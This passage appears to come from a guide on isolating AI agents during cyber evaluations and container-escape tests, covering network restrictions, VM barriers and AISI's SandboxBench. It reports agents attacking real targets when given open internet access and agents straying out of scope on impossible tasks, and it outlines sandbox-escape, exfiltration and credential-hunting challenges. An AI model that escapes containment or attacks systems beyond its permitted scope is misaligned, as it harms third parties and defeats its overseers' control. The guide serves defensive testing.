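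**A cyber range** needs powerful hacking tools, so most of the protection has to come from the host and network settings. METR requires cyber evaluations to run without access to the public internet or the surrounding infrastructure, unless the agreed scope of the test explicitly includes them. Willison found it entirely unsurprising that AISI's agents attacked real targets, given that they had open internet access and no classifiers. That is easier to say in hindsight, but a team asked beforehand for the worst plausible action would probably have named an attack on real targets.

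Strict settings can interfere with the hacking being tested. Attackers often run a port scan early on to check what services a machine offers. In some of Hawk's strict configurations, scans between the machines in a sandbox don't work, so METR tells testers to move tasks that need them to a separate evaluation. Testers should solve the challenge themselves inside the final sandbox to confirm that the restrictions haven't made it impossible, since impossible tasks seem to push agents out of scope.

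If the test needs an outside site, the technical lead should name it and explain why a copy wouldn't work, and the senior owner should approve only that site. The prompt should also state which systems the agent may attack.

**Container escape.** Hawk's "strict" level would be a mistake for the container in this test. It overrides any extra privileges that a task gives its containers, so it would remove some of the weaknesses the testers had planted. The testers would then record failures to escape that revealed nothing about the model.

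Testers need a weak container inside a strong barrier. Marchand and colleagues used a VM as that barrier, so the isolation level that matters is the VM's. The VM shouldn't hold real credentials or accept default logins, and testers should discard it after every attempt. They should also treat a crash as a warning, since a failed attack on the kernel can cause one.

AISI's *SandboxBench* is a related set of 15 challenges. Eight involve escaping from Docker containers, three getting data past network filters, and four finding planted credentials. Some challenges give the agent access to a Docker socket, which would be dangerous on a tester's own laptop, so testers must set an option acknowledging the risks before the benchmark will run. Setting this option doesn't confirm that the container is inside a VM, so the technical lead still has to check.
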